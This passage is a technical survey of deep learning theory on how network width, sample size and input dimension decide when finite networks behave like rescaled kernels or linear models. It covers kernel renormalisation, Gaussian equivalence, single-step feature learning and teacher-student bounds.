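Some directions in image data matter more than others, but images also have a smoothness that fully connected networks represent poorly: slightly stretching or bending a photograph rarely changes what it shows. Petrini and colleagues measured how much such deformations changed a model's predictions, compared with random noise of the same size. The kernel was less sensitive to them than the adapting network on all three data sets. Loss of smoothness is therefore a plausible cause of the adapting network's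 higher error, although the researchers showed only that the two occur together.

### Width sweeps from 2025 and 2026

More recent width sweeps confirm that networks approach their kernels, but provide less evidence about when this hurts. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512 with gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel. The inputs lie on a sphere in five dimensions, and the target is 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂x₃ + 0.04x₄² − 0.04. Over five runs, the wider networks' predictions and test errors came closer to the kernel's. This target is a poor test of whether width does harm, because in five dimensions a kernel has only 5 linear and 15 quadratic terms to learn.

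*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) makes a similar comparison for networks trained by gradient descent with added noise. Under standard scaling, the Gaussian-process limit did not predict the finite networks' results consistently across widths, but the discrepancy was negligible under a scaling that preserves feature learning.

*Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (Kim, Sun and Liang, 2026) compared wide networks with narrower ones, whose total number of hidden units grows more slowly than the sample size. The narrower networks predicted compositions of functions that each depend on only a few variables about as well as the wide ones, or better. The paper's theory of feature learning covers only the narrower networks, so it does not show that extra width is necessarily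 harmful.

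## Width and sample size growing in proportion: a rescaled kernel

The kernel of an infinitely wide network is fixed when the width k grows while the sample size n stays constant. If n grows in proportion to k, the labels can still change the kernel, however large the network becomes. But in a fully connected Bayesian network with one output, to leading order the labels only multiply the whole kernel by a single factor Q, which hardly affects what the network predicts on average.

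### The factor Q in a linear network

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this problem for networks whose hidden units output weighted sums of their inputs. Such a network can represent only linear functions of the input, but its output depends on products of weights from different layers, so the posterior over the weights is not simple.

With one hidden layer, the output is f(x) = Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·x)/√(kd). Hold the readout weights vᵢ at some values and let the hidden weights vary under their Gaussian prior. The output is then exactly a Gaussian process with kernel Q·K(x, x′), where

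K(x, x′) = x·x′/d and Q = (1/k) · Σ vᵢ².

The network is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes whose kernels differ only in scale. Under the prior, Q has a mean of one and a standard deviation of √(2/k).

For large k, the prior density of Q is roughly proportional to exp[−(k/2)(Q − 1 − ln Q)]. If the labels have no noise, their probability given Q is proportional to exp[−(n/2)(ln Q + s/Q)], with

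s = yᵀK⁻¹y/n.

The number s compares the size of the labels with what is typical under the prior. It is close to one if the labels really come from the Gaussian process with kernel K. Because one exponent is proportional to k and the other to n, the prior fixes Q at one when k grows alone. When n and k grow together, the posterior concentrates on the value that balances the two:

1 − Q = (n/k)(1 − s/Q),

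Q = ½ · [√((n/k − 1)² + 4(n/k)s) − (n/k − 1)].

Suppose there are 500 labels with s = 0.4. Lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the log-probability of the labels by 73. At width 200, the same change lowers the log-density of the prior by only 19, and the formula gives Q = 0.5. At width 20,000, it lowers the log-density by 1,931, and Q stays close to 1, at 0.985. As the width shrinks, Q tends to s, the scale that makes the labels most probable.

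The formula applies when n is smaller than the input dimension d, so that a linear network can fit the labels exactly. For L hidden layers of equal width, Li and Sompolinsky integrated out the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and found that the kernel's factor in the limit is exactly Q = uᴸ, where 1 − u = (n/k)(1 − s/uᴸ).

If the teacher is linear, s tends to the average of the teacher's squared readout weights. In the joint-widening comparison this average tends to one, so Q = 1 at every ratio n/k. For a fixed teacher with few hidden units, the average can be far from one, and a narrow student then adjusts its scale towards the teacher's.

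### Why a single factor changes so little

To find the mean prediction, put Q·K into the kernel regression formula, first without noise and then with noise of variance λ:

Q·K(x, X)[Q·K]⁻¹y = K(x, X)K⁻¹y,

Q·K(x, X)[Q·K + λI]⁻¹y = K(x, X)[K + (λ/Q)I]⁻¹y.

Without noise, Q cancels, and the mean prediction is the same at every width. With noise, Q only changes the effective ridge penalty from λ to λ/Q. Tuning the penalty of the infinite-width kernel can give the same prediction, so this scaling is degenerate for a fully connected network with one output.

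The posterior variance does change. Without noise it equals

Q · [K(x, x) − K(x, X)K⁻¹K(X, x)],

so a smaller Q means that networks drawn from the posterior agree more closely with one another. Most of these studies report the average test error of a single such network, which is the squared error of the mean prediction plus this variance. That error falls as the network narrows if s is below one, and rises if s is above one. It never has a minimum at an intermediate width. A student that predicts with the posterior mean avoids the variance altogether, so without noise its error does not depend on width at all.

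With several outputs, the scalar becomes a matrix with one row and one column per output. Each eigenvector is a combination of outputs with its own factor and so, when there is noise, its own penalty. A narrow network can penalise combinations absent from the labels more heavily than those present. This is probably how narrow students gained an advantage in Aitchison's experiment, where all ten outputs of the one-unit teacher were multiples of the same sum.

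### From linear to nonlinear hidden units

*A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues, 2022) extended the calculation to one hidden layer of nonlinear units. The derivation uses a weighted sum of one hidden unit's outputs over all n training inputs. If the inputs are only weakly correlated, a generalised central limit theorem makes this sum approximately Gaussian, although the individual outputs are not. The hidden unit then enters the calculation as a linear unit would, and the equation for Q is unchanged except that K is now the nonlinear network's limiting kernel.

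The approximation fails for some weightings of the examples. Pacelli and colleagues assume these weightings contribute negligibly and conjecture that the result is exact when n and k grow in proportion. For many activation functions and input distributions, the argument holds at least while n is of order d.

They tested the theory on networks with erf units, using two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained the networks by gradient descent with added noise, which eventually draws samples from the posterior. As predicted, test error rose steadily with width when s was below one and fell steadily when s was above one. A tighter prior on the readout weights lowers the error at every width because, according to the theory, it reduces the variance without changing the noise-free mean prediction.

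In ReLU networks, s grows without bound as layers are added, because the limiting kernel develops eigenvalues close to zero. With 100 training examples and n/k = 0.1, finite networks did better than the infinite-width prediction only on MNIST, and only with fewer than three hidden layers.

### Tests on networks with about ten layers

With several nonlinear layers, each layer's kernel is a random nonlinear function of the one before, and no exact formula for the posterior is known. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approximation in which the kernels fluctuate as they would in a linear network. The network's kernel is then Q·K_L, where K_L is the limiting kernel for L hidden layers and Q is a product of L factors, one per layer. Physicists call this change in the kernel "renormalisation". The factors are the values that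 minimise a function of L variables. The approximation is exact only for linear networks, so its usefulness for other networks has to be tested by experiment.

These experiments used erf and ReLU networks with up to about ten hidden layers and sample sizes of up to about a thousand. The data were two-class tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10, plus Gaussian inputs with a linear teacher. In the main comparisons every layer had 200 units, and n/k went up to 2.5. For each setting, Baglioni and colleagues sampled on the order of ten million networks from the posterior. On average over the data sets, the theory explained 95 to 99 percent of the difference between these networks and the infinite-width prediction, for both training and test error.

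This is strong support because the difference was often large. For ReLU networks on Gaussian data, the finite-width error crossed the infinite-width error at about three layers, and the theory reproduced the crossing. A first-order correction in n/k could not reproduce it, because that correction has the same sign at every depth.

The theory failed in two ways, both at n/k = 2.5. On Gaussian inputs, it was very accurate for one hidden layer but became gradually less accurate as layers were added. For erf networks, its predicted test error was off by at most 5 to 8 percent. Errors may accumulate from layer to layer, or the network may adapt to particular directions in a way that a scalar cannot describe.

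The other failure occurred in ReLU networks with six or more layers on the CIFAR-10 task, where training and test error suddenly fell well below the predicted values. The sampler first settled on a plateau that agreed with the theory, sometimes for millions of steps, and then moved to a state with lower error. Four different sampling algorithms gave the same result, and the drop became sharper when n and k increased together, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the sampler or of small networks. Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism that explains it. If the drop persists at larger sizes, deep networks at this ratio can reach lower error than a rescaled kernel can.

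Where the theory does hold, finite width mainly changes the predictor's variance. Baglioni and colleagues also compared standard scaling with mean-field scaling, which makes the hidden units adapt more strongly. They used ReLU networks with four hidden layers and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. Mean-field scaling gave a substantially lower test error, almost entirely because the variance was smaller. The error of the mean prediction was similar under both scalings, so averaging the predictions of many networks before measuring the error would remove much of this advantage.

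### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, which shares its weights across the patches of an image, the labels can change more than the kernel's scale. Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, analysed a network with one convolutional layer and no pooling. When n grows in proportion to the number of channels, the kernel becomes

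(1/p) · Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ(x, x′),

where p is the number of patches and Kᵢⱼ compares patch i of one image with patch j of the other. With infinitely many channels, Qᵢⱼ is one for i = j and zero otherwise, so the kernel compares only patches in the same position. At finite width, the labels determine how much weight each pair of positions gets. These weights do not cancel from the mean prediction, because they change the shape of the kernel. A network that uses different weights at each position does not have this freedom.

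*A self-consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects* (Naveh and Ringel, 2021) studies a linear teacher-student model in which the possible gain is clearest. The model divides the input into non-overlapping windows, and the teacher applies the same weights to every window before combining the results. With 30 windows of 30 coordinates each, a one-channel teacher has 30 shared weights and 30 readout weights, so by parameter count a finite student should need about 60 examples. The student's limiting kernel does not encode the weight sharing and treats the input as 900 unrelated coordinates, so it needs on the order of 900 examples. In terms of Qᵢⱼ, the student can learn how to combine the windows, which leaves a regression on only 30 coordinates. The theory agreed well with simulations of this model, including far from the infinite-width limit.

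The teacher here has exactly the structure that the student can exploit, but on real images, Baglioni and colleagues found that reducing the number of channels could worsen generalization. They trained deeper convolutional networks on 500 Fashion-MNIST images. In two networks of different design that learned to tell pullovers from coats, fewer channels lowered the training error but raised the test error. In a ten-class task, test accuracy peaked slightly at an intermediate width. The mean predictions for individual images did shift away from the infinite-width ones, as the theory predicts, but a kernel that adapts to 500 examples does not necessarily improve predictions on new ones.

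### Branching networks

A branching network adds up the outputs of several separate subnetworks. Zhang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *When narrower is better*, studied such networks for predicting a label at each node of a graph. One branch uses a node's own features, the next averages them over neighbouring nodes, and further branches average over larger neighbourhoods. The hidden units are linear. With B branches, the kernel is

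(1/B) · Σ Q_b K_b, with b running from 1 to B,

where Q_b is the average squared readout weight of branch b. A factor common to all branches would cancel from the noise-free mean prediction, but the ratios between the factors do not. If one Q_b falls to zero, for example, the network ignores that branch.

In the infinite-width limit, every branch has the same factor regardless of the labels. Zhang and Sompolinsky proved that, without noise and with a very wide teacher of the same design, the equations for Q_b have a solution as n/k goes to infinity in which each student branch matches the strength of the corresponding teacher branch. In their test with a two-branch teacher, a student of width 4 closely reproduced both branch strengths, while the two branches of a student of width 1,024 remained almost equally strong.

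In this comparison the teacher is fixed and wide, and narrowing the student still helps. The student only has to learn how much each branch contributes, not the teacher's individual hidden units, and a narrow student's prior penalizes that adjustment less.

In the teacher-student experiment, narrowing the student reduced the squared error of the mean prediction, but under a tight prior it increased the variance, so the total error could rise or fall. Variance dominated the error on Cora, a standard graph data set with 2,708 nodes, and for a network with a linear and a ReLU branch on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sompolinsky suggest averaging several networks, which would reduce the variance and make the benefit of narrow branches easier to see.

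### Feature learning without a better prediction

Researchers disagree about whether a rescaled kernel counts as feature learning, partly because two different objects are called kernels. One is the hidden-layer kernel, K_W, which measures how similarly the trained hidden units respond to different inputs. The other is the effective kernel, Q·K, which gives the distribution of the network's outputs.

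In a linear network with one hidden layer that fits noise-free labels, the hidden layer's kernel on the training inputs gains the term yyᵀ/(kQ). This term makes inputs with the same label more similar. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is proportional to n/k for labels of order one, so it vanishes when k grows alone but not when n and k grow in proportion. If n is larger than k, the hidden weights must change for the network to fit the labels, as Li and Sompolinsky point out.

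But the new feature is g(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y, which is the fixed kernel's prediction. Adding g(x)g(x′) to the kernel K leaves the noise-free prediction unchanged, because regression with K already gives g. The feature that the hidden units learn therefore does not improve the mean prediction on this task.

Baglioni and colleagues saw the same combination in a nonlinear network with four hidden layers under mean-field scaling. The kernel of its last hidden layer had a strong block structure, with images of the same class much more similar to each other than to images of the other class. The effective kernel had no such blocks, yet it predicted the test error well. So a visible change in the hidden units is not evidence that the network predicts better than a fixed kernel.

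Aiudi and colleagues conclude that, for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, an infinite-width kernel with a well-chosen prior does at least as well as any finite network in this regime, because Q acts only through the readout prior. They limit the claim to Bayesian learning and standard scaling, and note that other effects may matter when n approaches the number of weights. Zhang and Sompolinsky also describe their networks as "lazy", meaning that the hidden units barely adapt, although the branches adjust to the labels.

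Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, follow every entry of each layer's n × n kernel. They report that this captures how the kernels of deep nonlinear networks adapt to the target, which scalar theories miss. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the two kinds of change "kernel rescaling" and "kernel adaptation", and notes that for the mean output of a linear network, adaptation reduces to an effective rescaling.

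Baglioni and colleagues reply that the scalar theory should be the baseline, because a theory of full matrices can look successful when compared only with the infinite-width limit, even if one number accounts for most of the improvement. This is fair, and their results support it for moderate depth and n/k up to about one. The baseline fails for the abrupt drop in deeper networks, which may require a richer theory.

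Baglioni and colleagues also argue that n/k may be a more fundamental way to classify finite networks than the usual division into "lazy" and "rich", which depends on how the output is scaled. In their experiments, changing the output scaling mostly changed the variance, while n/k determined whether the infinite-width theory worked. However, n/k does not determine whether a change in the kernel is useful. At the same n/k, the kernel is rescaled by a scalar in a fully connected network with one output, but by a matrix in a convolutional network. Baglioni and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the two output scalings give different mean predictions on other tasks.

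The scalar theory also does not cover every narrow network. Pacelli and colleagues do not expect their theory to apply when n is much larger than k. For the Bayesian networks that did best in Pleiss and Cunningham's experiments, n/k was between about 14 and 125, so their advantage over the infinite-width limit does not contradict the scalar result. These networks also had few input coordinates, whereas even the fixed kernel loses its nonlinear part if the input dimension d grows in proportion to n and k.

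## Width, samples and dimension in proportion: the network reduces to a linear model

When the width k and the sample size n grow together, the labels can rescale the kernel of a fully connected network but hardly change its shape. If the input dimension d grows in the same proportion, the kernel also becomes effectively linear, as El Karoui's theorem suggests. In the matched setting with random Gaussian weights, this does not hurt performance, because no method can learn more than the linear part of such a teacher from so few examples. If the teacher instead depends on a single direction, a network can learn much more of it than a kernel method can at the same proportions.

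### Why the nonlinear part acts as noise

The teacher is a two-layer network with k hidden units, an odd activation function such as tanh, and standard Gaussian weights in both layers. The student has the same width. The input dimension d, the number of training examples n and the width k all grow with n/d and k/d fixed, so the teacher has on the order of d² weights while the training set has on the order of d examples. With d = 500, k = 700 and n = 1,000, there are about 350 weights per example.

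Gaussian equivalence replaces the output σ(zᵢ) of each hidden unit with

μ₁zᵢ + √ε · ζᵢ, where ε = average of σ(z)² − μ₁²

and ζᵢ is independent standard Gaussian noise. The first term is the unit's linear part, and the second has the same variance as everything else in σ. The true remainder, σ(zᵢ) − μ₁zᵢ, is not random at all, since the input determines it. But it is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input, and the remainders of different units are almost uncorrelated with one another. Two random weight vectors have an overlap wᵢ·wⱼ/d of about 1/√d, and for an odd activation function the remainders correlate only through the cube and higher powers of this overlap. At d = 500 the overlap is about 0.045 and its cube about 0.00009.

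Summing over the hidden units turns the whole teacher into

y = μ₁ · θ·x/√d + √ε · ξ, with θ = Σ vᵢwᵢ/√k,

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each example. The d entries of θ are themselves nearly standard Gaussian. So the problem has become linear regression with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, for which ridge regression is Bayes-optimal. Any noise in the labels simply adds to ε.

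Mathematicians had already proved this equivalence for networks whose hidden weights stay frozen at random values. Training could break it, because a student whose hidden units line up with the teacher's could predict part of the remainder. Cui and colleagues had two reasons to expect the equivalence to hold after training. First, in the matched setting, a draw from the posterior has the same distribution as the teacher's weights, so the trained weights, taken alone, are as random as frozen ones. Second, the student has far too little data to find the teacher's units. In the committee machines of Aubin and colleagues, specialisation took a number of examples proportional to kd, which is of order d² here. Cui and colleagues therefore conjectured that the overlap between any student unit and any teacher unit stays of order 1/√d, about what would occur by chance.

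### Ridge regression reaches the Bayes-optimal error

With these conjectures and the replica method, they derived a formula for the Bayes-optimal error. For inputs with independent coordinates and labels without noise, it amounts to ε + e, where e is the error on the linear part and solves

e = μ₁²(e + ε) / (e + ε + μ₁²n/d).

With no data, e equals μ₁², the full variance of the linear part. As n/d grows, e falls to zero and the error falls to ε. The error does not depend on the width k, so when the teacher and student are widened together, a pair of width d/2 has the same error as a pair of width 5d.

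Ridge regression attains this error by minimising Σ (y − w·x/√d)² + λ‖w‖² with the best penalty, λ = ε/μ₁². This λ is the ratio of noise to signal in the equivalent linear problem.

Kernel regression also attains the Bayes-optimal error. As in El Karoui's theorem, the kernel's nonlinear part acts as a ridge penalty, so the explicit penalty only has to make up the rest of the optimal total. If the kernel comes from the teacher's activation function and the labels have no noise, the best explicit penalty is exactly zero. If the kernel is more nonlinear than the teacher, the best explicit penalty is negative. For a teacher with tanh(2z) units and a kernel built from sign units, Cui and colleagues found that the best penalty was about −0.24, and the kernel's error in simulations with this penalty matched the Bayes-optimal curve.

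The main test by Cui and colleagues used d = 500 and noise-free teachers with one or two hidden layers of 700 tanh(2z) units. Over 30 trials, tuned ridge regression and tuned kernel regression both matched the predicted optimum. Frozen random features did worse, because a random hidden layer of finite width distorts the coordinates in which the target is linear. Cui and colleagues also trained every layer of a network of width 1,500 by gradient descent. Its hidden units could adapt, but its error did not fall below the predicted optimum, so it gained nothing over a linear fit.

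Still, if one training method fails to beat the formula, that is weak evidence that the formula gives the true optimum. A more direct check is to sample the posterior itself. For a network with d = k = 1,000 and ReLU units shifted to have mean zero, the average error over 20 teachers agreed well with the prediction. ReLU has a quadratic part, so the equivalence does not seem to need an odd activation function, although the derivation assumes one for simplicity.

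When the labels are only the signs of the teacher's output, linear methods come very close to the optimum without reaching it. For a tanh(2z) teacher with two hidden layers, the misclassification rate was above the optimum by about 0.0001 for logistic regression and about 0.001 for ridge regression on the signs.

### The erf teacher in numbers

Suppose the hidden units compute erf(z), which is steeper than the erf(z/√2) used in soft committee machines, and z has variance one. The average of erf(z)² is (2/π)·arcsin(2/3), or 0.465, which is also the variance of the teacher's output. The linear coefficient μ₁ is 2/√(3π), or 0.651, so the linear part has variance 4/(3π), or 0.424. The nonlinear part has the remaining variance, 0.040 (each figure is rounded separately).

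Putting these values into the formula gives the Bayes-optimal error for noise-free labels.

| n/d | Error on the linear part | Total error | Share of the output's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.283 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.152 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.074 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.053 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 10% |
| limit of large n/d | 0 | 0.040 | 9% |

Beyond n = 4d, more data barely helps. The remaining 0.040 is indistinguishable from label noise for any learner, even though the labels are the exact outputs of a deterministic teacher. The best ridge penalty is 0.040/0.424, or about 0.095, whereas a noiseless linear teacher would need none.

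### Removing the layers one at a time

Camilli and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2025 for networks of any fixed depth. They assume that the inputs and all the teacher's weights are standard Gaussian, and that the labels have Gaussian noise. The activation function must be odd and twice differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives, which allows tanh and erf but excludes ReLU. The teacher's output may also pass through another function before the noise is added, if that function meets the same conditions.

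The theorem removes the last hidden layer and pays for it with noise. Let s be the variance of the inputs that this layer's units receive, and let Z be a standard Gaussian variable. The new teacher reads its output directly from the layer below, multiplied by

g = average of σ′(√s·Z),

and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance

average of σ(√s·Z)² − s·g².

The layer below is now the last one, and repeating the same step removes layers until only a linear function of the input is left.

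In a teacher with two hidden layers of erf units, both layers contribute noise. The first layer's outputs have variance 0.465, so s = 0.465 for the second layer. Removing the second layer multiplies the signal by 0.812 and adds noise of variance 0.013. Removing the first multiplies the signal by 0.651 and adds noise of variance 0.040, which the second layer's factor of 0.812 reduces to 0.026. The result is a linear teacher with signal variance 0.280 and noise variance 0.040. The unlearnable share of the output's variance is 12 percent, compared with 9 percent for one hidden layer, so the added depth makes this teacher somewhat harder to learn at these sample sizes.

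Camilli and colleagues measure the difference between the two teachers by mutual information, the amount that the data reveal about the teacher's weights and the added noise. Let d_m be the smallest layer size, counting the input dimension. Per training example, removing a layer changes the mutual information by at most a constant times

(1 + √(n/d_m) + n/d_m) / √d_m.

When all the sizes grow in proportion, this bound shrinks as 1/√d_m. It still vanishes if n grows faster than d_m, as long as n grows more slowly than d_m^(3/2). For d_m = 1,000, d_m^(3/2) is about 31,600, but the constant in the bound is unspecified, so we can't use it to find the n at which a particular network stops behaving like a linear model. Equal information then implies that the Bayes-optimal errors are equal in the limit.

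The proof builds a continuous family of teachers, from the original network to the network with one layer fewer, gives each teacher a matched student, and shows that the information barely changes along the way. The difficult terms come from pairs of training examples, because there are about n² pairs and even small contributions could add up. Each pair's contribution is small because independent inputs are nearly perpendicular, and so are their images in every hidden layer. The choice of g then cancels the leading part of each contribution.

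Two years earlier, Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, had proved a weaker version for one hidden layer. Their bound was

√[(1 + n/d)(n/k + n/d^(3/2) + 1/√d)],

up to a constant. The term n/k vanishes only if the width is much larger than the sample size. With k, n and d in proportion it stays fixed, and the three authors wrote that they could not tell whether the equivalence held there. This was a serious gap, because a network much wider than its sample size is already close to its fixed kernel, and the proportional case was the one in doubt. The 2025 theorem removes the condition on width, extends to deeper networks and improves the rate. With n proportional to d, the old bound shrinks at best as d^(−1/4), and the new one shrinks as d^(−1/2).

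The theorem equates the optimal error of a network learning from a network teacher's labels with that of a linear model learning from a linear teacher's labels. It does not by itself prove that a linear model trained on the network teacher's labels does as well as the network. That claim rests on Cui and colleagues' calculations for ridge regression, which their simulations support.

Neither theorem applies if k stays fixed while d grows. In the 2025 bound, d_m would equal the fixed width k, so the bound would not shrink. This agrees with the theory of narrow networks, where a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find the teacher's hidden units.

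When all widths are proportional to d, this scaling is degenerate because there is too little data. The limit holds for every learning method, so changing the student's width, output scaling or training algorithm cannot remove it. Camilli and colleagues conclude from counting weights that the linear description should fail when n is of order d². At that sample size, an experiment by Cui and colleagues shows networks performing far better than kernels. The theorem by Camilli and colleagues does not cover sample sizes between d^(3/2) and d².

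### A teacher with a single direction

The result also depends on how the teacher spreads its output over its hidden units. With Gaussian readout weights, each unit contributes only about 1/k of the variance. Nguyen and Barbier give a condition for a hidden unit to be recoverable, which makes the consequence easy to see. If the squared readout weights add up to one, then

(n/d) · vᵢ² / (noise variance + Bayes-optimal error)

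must exceed a threshold set by the activation function. For equal weights, vᵢ² is 1/k and n must be of order kd. A unit that carries a fixed share of the output needs only n of order d. (They derive the condition for n much larger than d, so at n proportional to d it indicates only the order of magnitude.)

The extreme case is a teacher with a single unit, y = σ*(x·β), where β has length one. In a fixed-teacher comparison, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022, *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*) trained students with width proportional to n and d on this teacher's outputs.

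As on the staircase, smooth rotation-invariant kernels learn at most the linear part of this teacher, and the same holds for the frozen features and tangent kernel of the untrained student. For an erf teacher, their error is therefore at least 0.040.

Ba and colleagues then trained the student's hidden weights for one step of gradient descent and fitted the readout weights by ridge regression on n fresh examples. The initial readout weights are √k times smaller than under standard scaling, as in mean-field scaling. To a good approximation, the gradient step moves every hidden weight vector along the same direction, the label-weighted average of the inputs, by an amount proportional to its own readout weight.

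This common direction is an estimate of β. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the cosine of the angle between the two as

√[μ₁² / (μ₁² + (d/n) · variance of the labels)],

where μ₁ belongs to the teacher. For a noise-free erf teacher, the cosine is 0.69 at n = d and 0.95 at n = 10d, while a random direction would have a cosine of about 1/√d. So a single step can find the teacher's direction. Whether the student can use it depends on the length of the step.

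If the learning rate stays fixed as the sizes grow, the step changes the input to each hidden unit by only about 1/√k. Ba and colleagues proved that Gaussian equivalence still holds after such a step if the activation function is odd. The trained features improve on the frozen ones at every fixed ratio of n, k and d, but they only learn the linear part of the teacher better, and the error stays above the kernel floor. The improvement also fades as k/d grows, so a wider student again gains less from training its hidden layer.

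A learning rate proportional to √k changes the input to each unit by an amount of order one, and Gaussian equivalence fails. Let u = x·β, and suppose the estimated direction is accurate. Each hidden unit then receives c·u plus its original random input, where c varies between units because the readout weights do. Averaging over many units with the same c removes the random input and leaves a smoothed activation function of c·u. For erf units, the smoothed function is erf(c·u/√3), so ridge regression can reproduce the teacher erf(u) by putting its weight on the units with c close to √3.

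For an erf student and an erf teacher, Ba and colleagues proved that the error after one large step is at most of order d/n once n/d exceeds some constant, so it falls below any fixed floor as n/d grows. With tanh in both networks, they proved only that the error falls below the kernel floor. In simulations with d = 512 and k = 1,024, the erf student's error also fell below that floor. The fresh examples for the readout do not explain the advantage, because the kernel's floor is the same at every fixed n/d.

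The proved bound shows an advantage only for student-teacher pairs where the best smoothed activation function fits very well, because the bound includes ten times that function's error. The teacher also needs a linear part, because without one the weighted average of the inputs contains no information about β.

The same large step does not help a student whose teacher has k Gaussian units. One step can find a direction in this teacher too, θ = Σ vᵢwᵢ/√k, but each unit overlaps with θ by only about 1/√d. The nonlinear parts of the units are therefore tiny along θ, and the teacher is almost linear in that direction. Learning a nonlinear function of θ·x gains nothing, and the theorem of Camilli and colleagues shows that no other method can do better.

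### Steps of intermediate length, and a second step

As the learning rate increases between these two values, the student learns nonlinear terms one degree at a time. Moniri and colleagues studied a learning rate proportional to n^α, with α between 0 and 1/2. The step then changes a unit's input by about n^(α − 1/2). Expanding the activation function in powers of this change gives one new feature for each power of the coordinate along the estimated direction. The m-th power contributes little to each entry of the n × k table of hidden outputs, but its pattern is consistent across examples and units, so it stands out from the random background once α exceeds (m − 1)/(2m).

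For α below 1/4, only the linear feature appears and the student learns nothing nonlinear. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the student also learns the teacher's quadratic part, and the cubic feature appears at 1/3. So Gaussian equivalence fails gradually as the step size grows.

At the full step length, every degree is present. In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting student by a conditional form of Gaussian equivalence and derive its test error with the replica method. The student can fit a nonlinear function of the coordinate along the learned direction, but in all perpendicular directions it remains a linear model with noise. In their simulation with tanh units and d = k = 2,000, the student's output along the teacher's direction was a straight line without the gradient step and followed the tanh curve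 closely when the step used 2.5d examples.

*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) shows that when n is proportional to d, a single large gradient step learns only one direction, even if the teacher depends on several.

A second step can relax both restrictions, according to *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026). If the two learning rates grow as k^α₁ and k^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step adds up to α₂/(½ − α₁) new directions, rounded down. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45, for example, it adds two. If the second step uses fresh examples, the student can still learn only directions along which the teacher has a linear part. If the second step reuses the first step's examples, then for suitable learning rates the student can also learn directions along which the teacher has no linear part, with k, n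 and d still in proportion.

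## Samples growing as the square of the dimension: hidden units become learnable

A teacher whose width is proportional to the input dimension d has on the order of d² hidden weights. When the sample size n is of order d, the number of weights per example grows with d, and no method beats a linear fit. When n grows as d², the number of examples per weight stays fixed, and if that ratio exceeds a threshold, the best possible student can identify the teacher's individual hidden units. Gradient descent often fails to find them in a reasonable time, even with several times the threshold number of examples.

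### An experiment with 30 input coordinates

Cui and colleagues studied this regime numerically before any theory covered it. Their teachers had 30 input coordinates, 20 hidden units and 620 weights in total, and produced labels without noise. The hidden units computed ReLU in one experiment and erf(2z) in the other. They trained a student with 30 hidden units for 2,000 passes through the data using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight.

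With on the order of d² examples (d² is 900 here), the student's mean squared error fell to about 0.00001. Kernel regression with the best penalty had an error about 1,000 times larger, and ridge regression's error was larger still. The staircase for fixed kernels explains both failures. At this sample size, a kernel can learn at most the linear and quadratic parts of the target. The remaining parts of a ReLU teacher have a variance of 0.011, about 1,000 times the student's error. A linear model also misses the quadratic part, so its error cannot fall below 0.091.

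The student had ten more units than its teacher, which did no visible harm. But the experiment used only 30 coordinates, and it does not show how training time grows with d.

### Teachers with squared hidden units

The first formula for the optimal error in this regime came from Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*. They took the special case in which each hidden unit squares its input and all readout weights are equal:

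y = (1/k) · Σᵢ (wᵢ·x)²/d = xᵀSx/d, with S = (1/k) · Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ.

The teacher and student both have width k. Each label is a linear function of the entries of the d × d matrix S, so the task is linear regression with the useful prior knowledge that S is an average of k random rank-one matrices.

Without label noise, the optimal student recovers S exactly once n exceeds, to leading order,

kd − k²/2 if k ≤ d, and d²/2 if k ≥ d.

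For d = 200 and k = 100, the threshold is 15,000 examples, although the teacher has 20,000 hidden weights. The threshold is lower because rotating the set of weight vectors, which replaces each with a combination of all of them, leaves S and every label unchanged. About k²/2 of the kd adjustable numbers therefore have no effect on the function. For the same reason, no amount of data can identify the individual hidden units, and the student reaches zero error without specialising.

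A fixed kernel cannot use the low rank of S. It has to estimate the coefficients of about d²/2 products of coordinates separately, so it fails to learn at least a fraction 1 − 2n/d² of the quadratic part. In the example, it still misses 25 percent at the sample size where the optimal error reaches zero.

This advantage shrinks as teacher and student widen together. Once k reaches d, the matrix S has full rank, and the optimal student also needs d²/2 examples for exact recovery. With slightly fewer examples, its error is half the kernel's minimum error at k = 2d and 90 percent of it at k = 10d. As k/d goes to infinity, the two errors become equal at every sample size, so the scaling is degenerate again even though n is of order d².

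Maillard and colleagues derived their formula with the replica method and sketched a proof that left two steps as conjectures. *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) has since proved the predicted limits for noisy labels and any fixed ratio k/d other than one.

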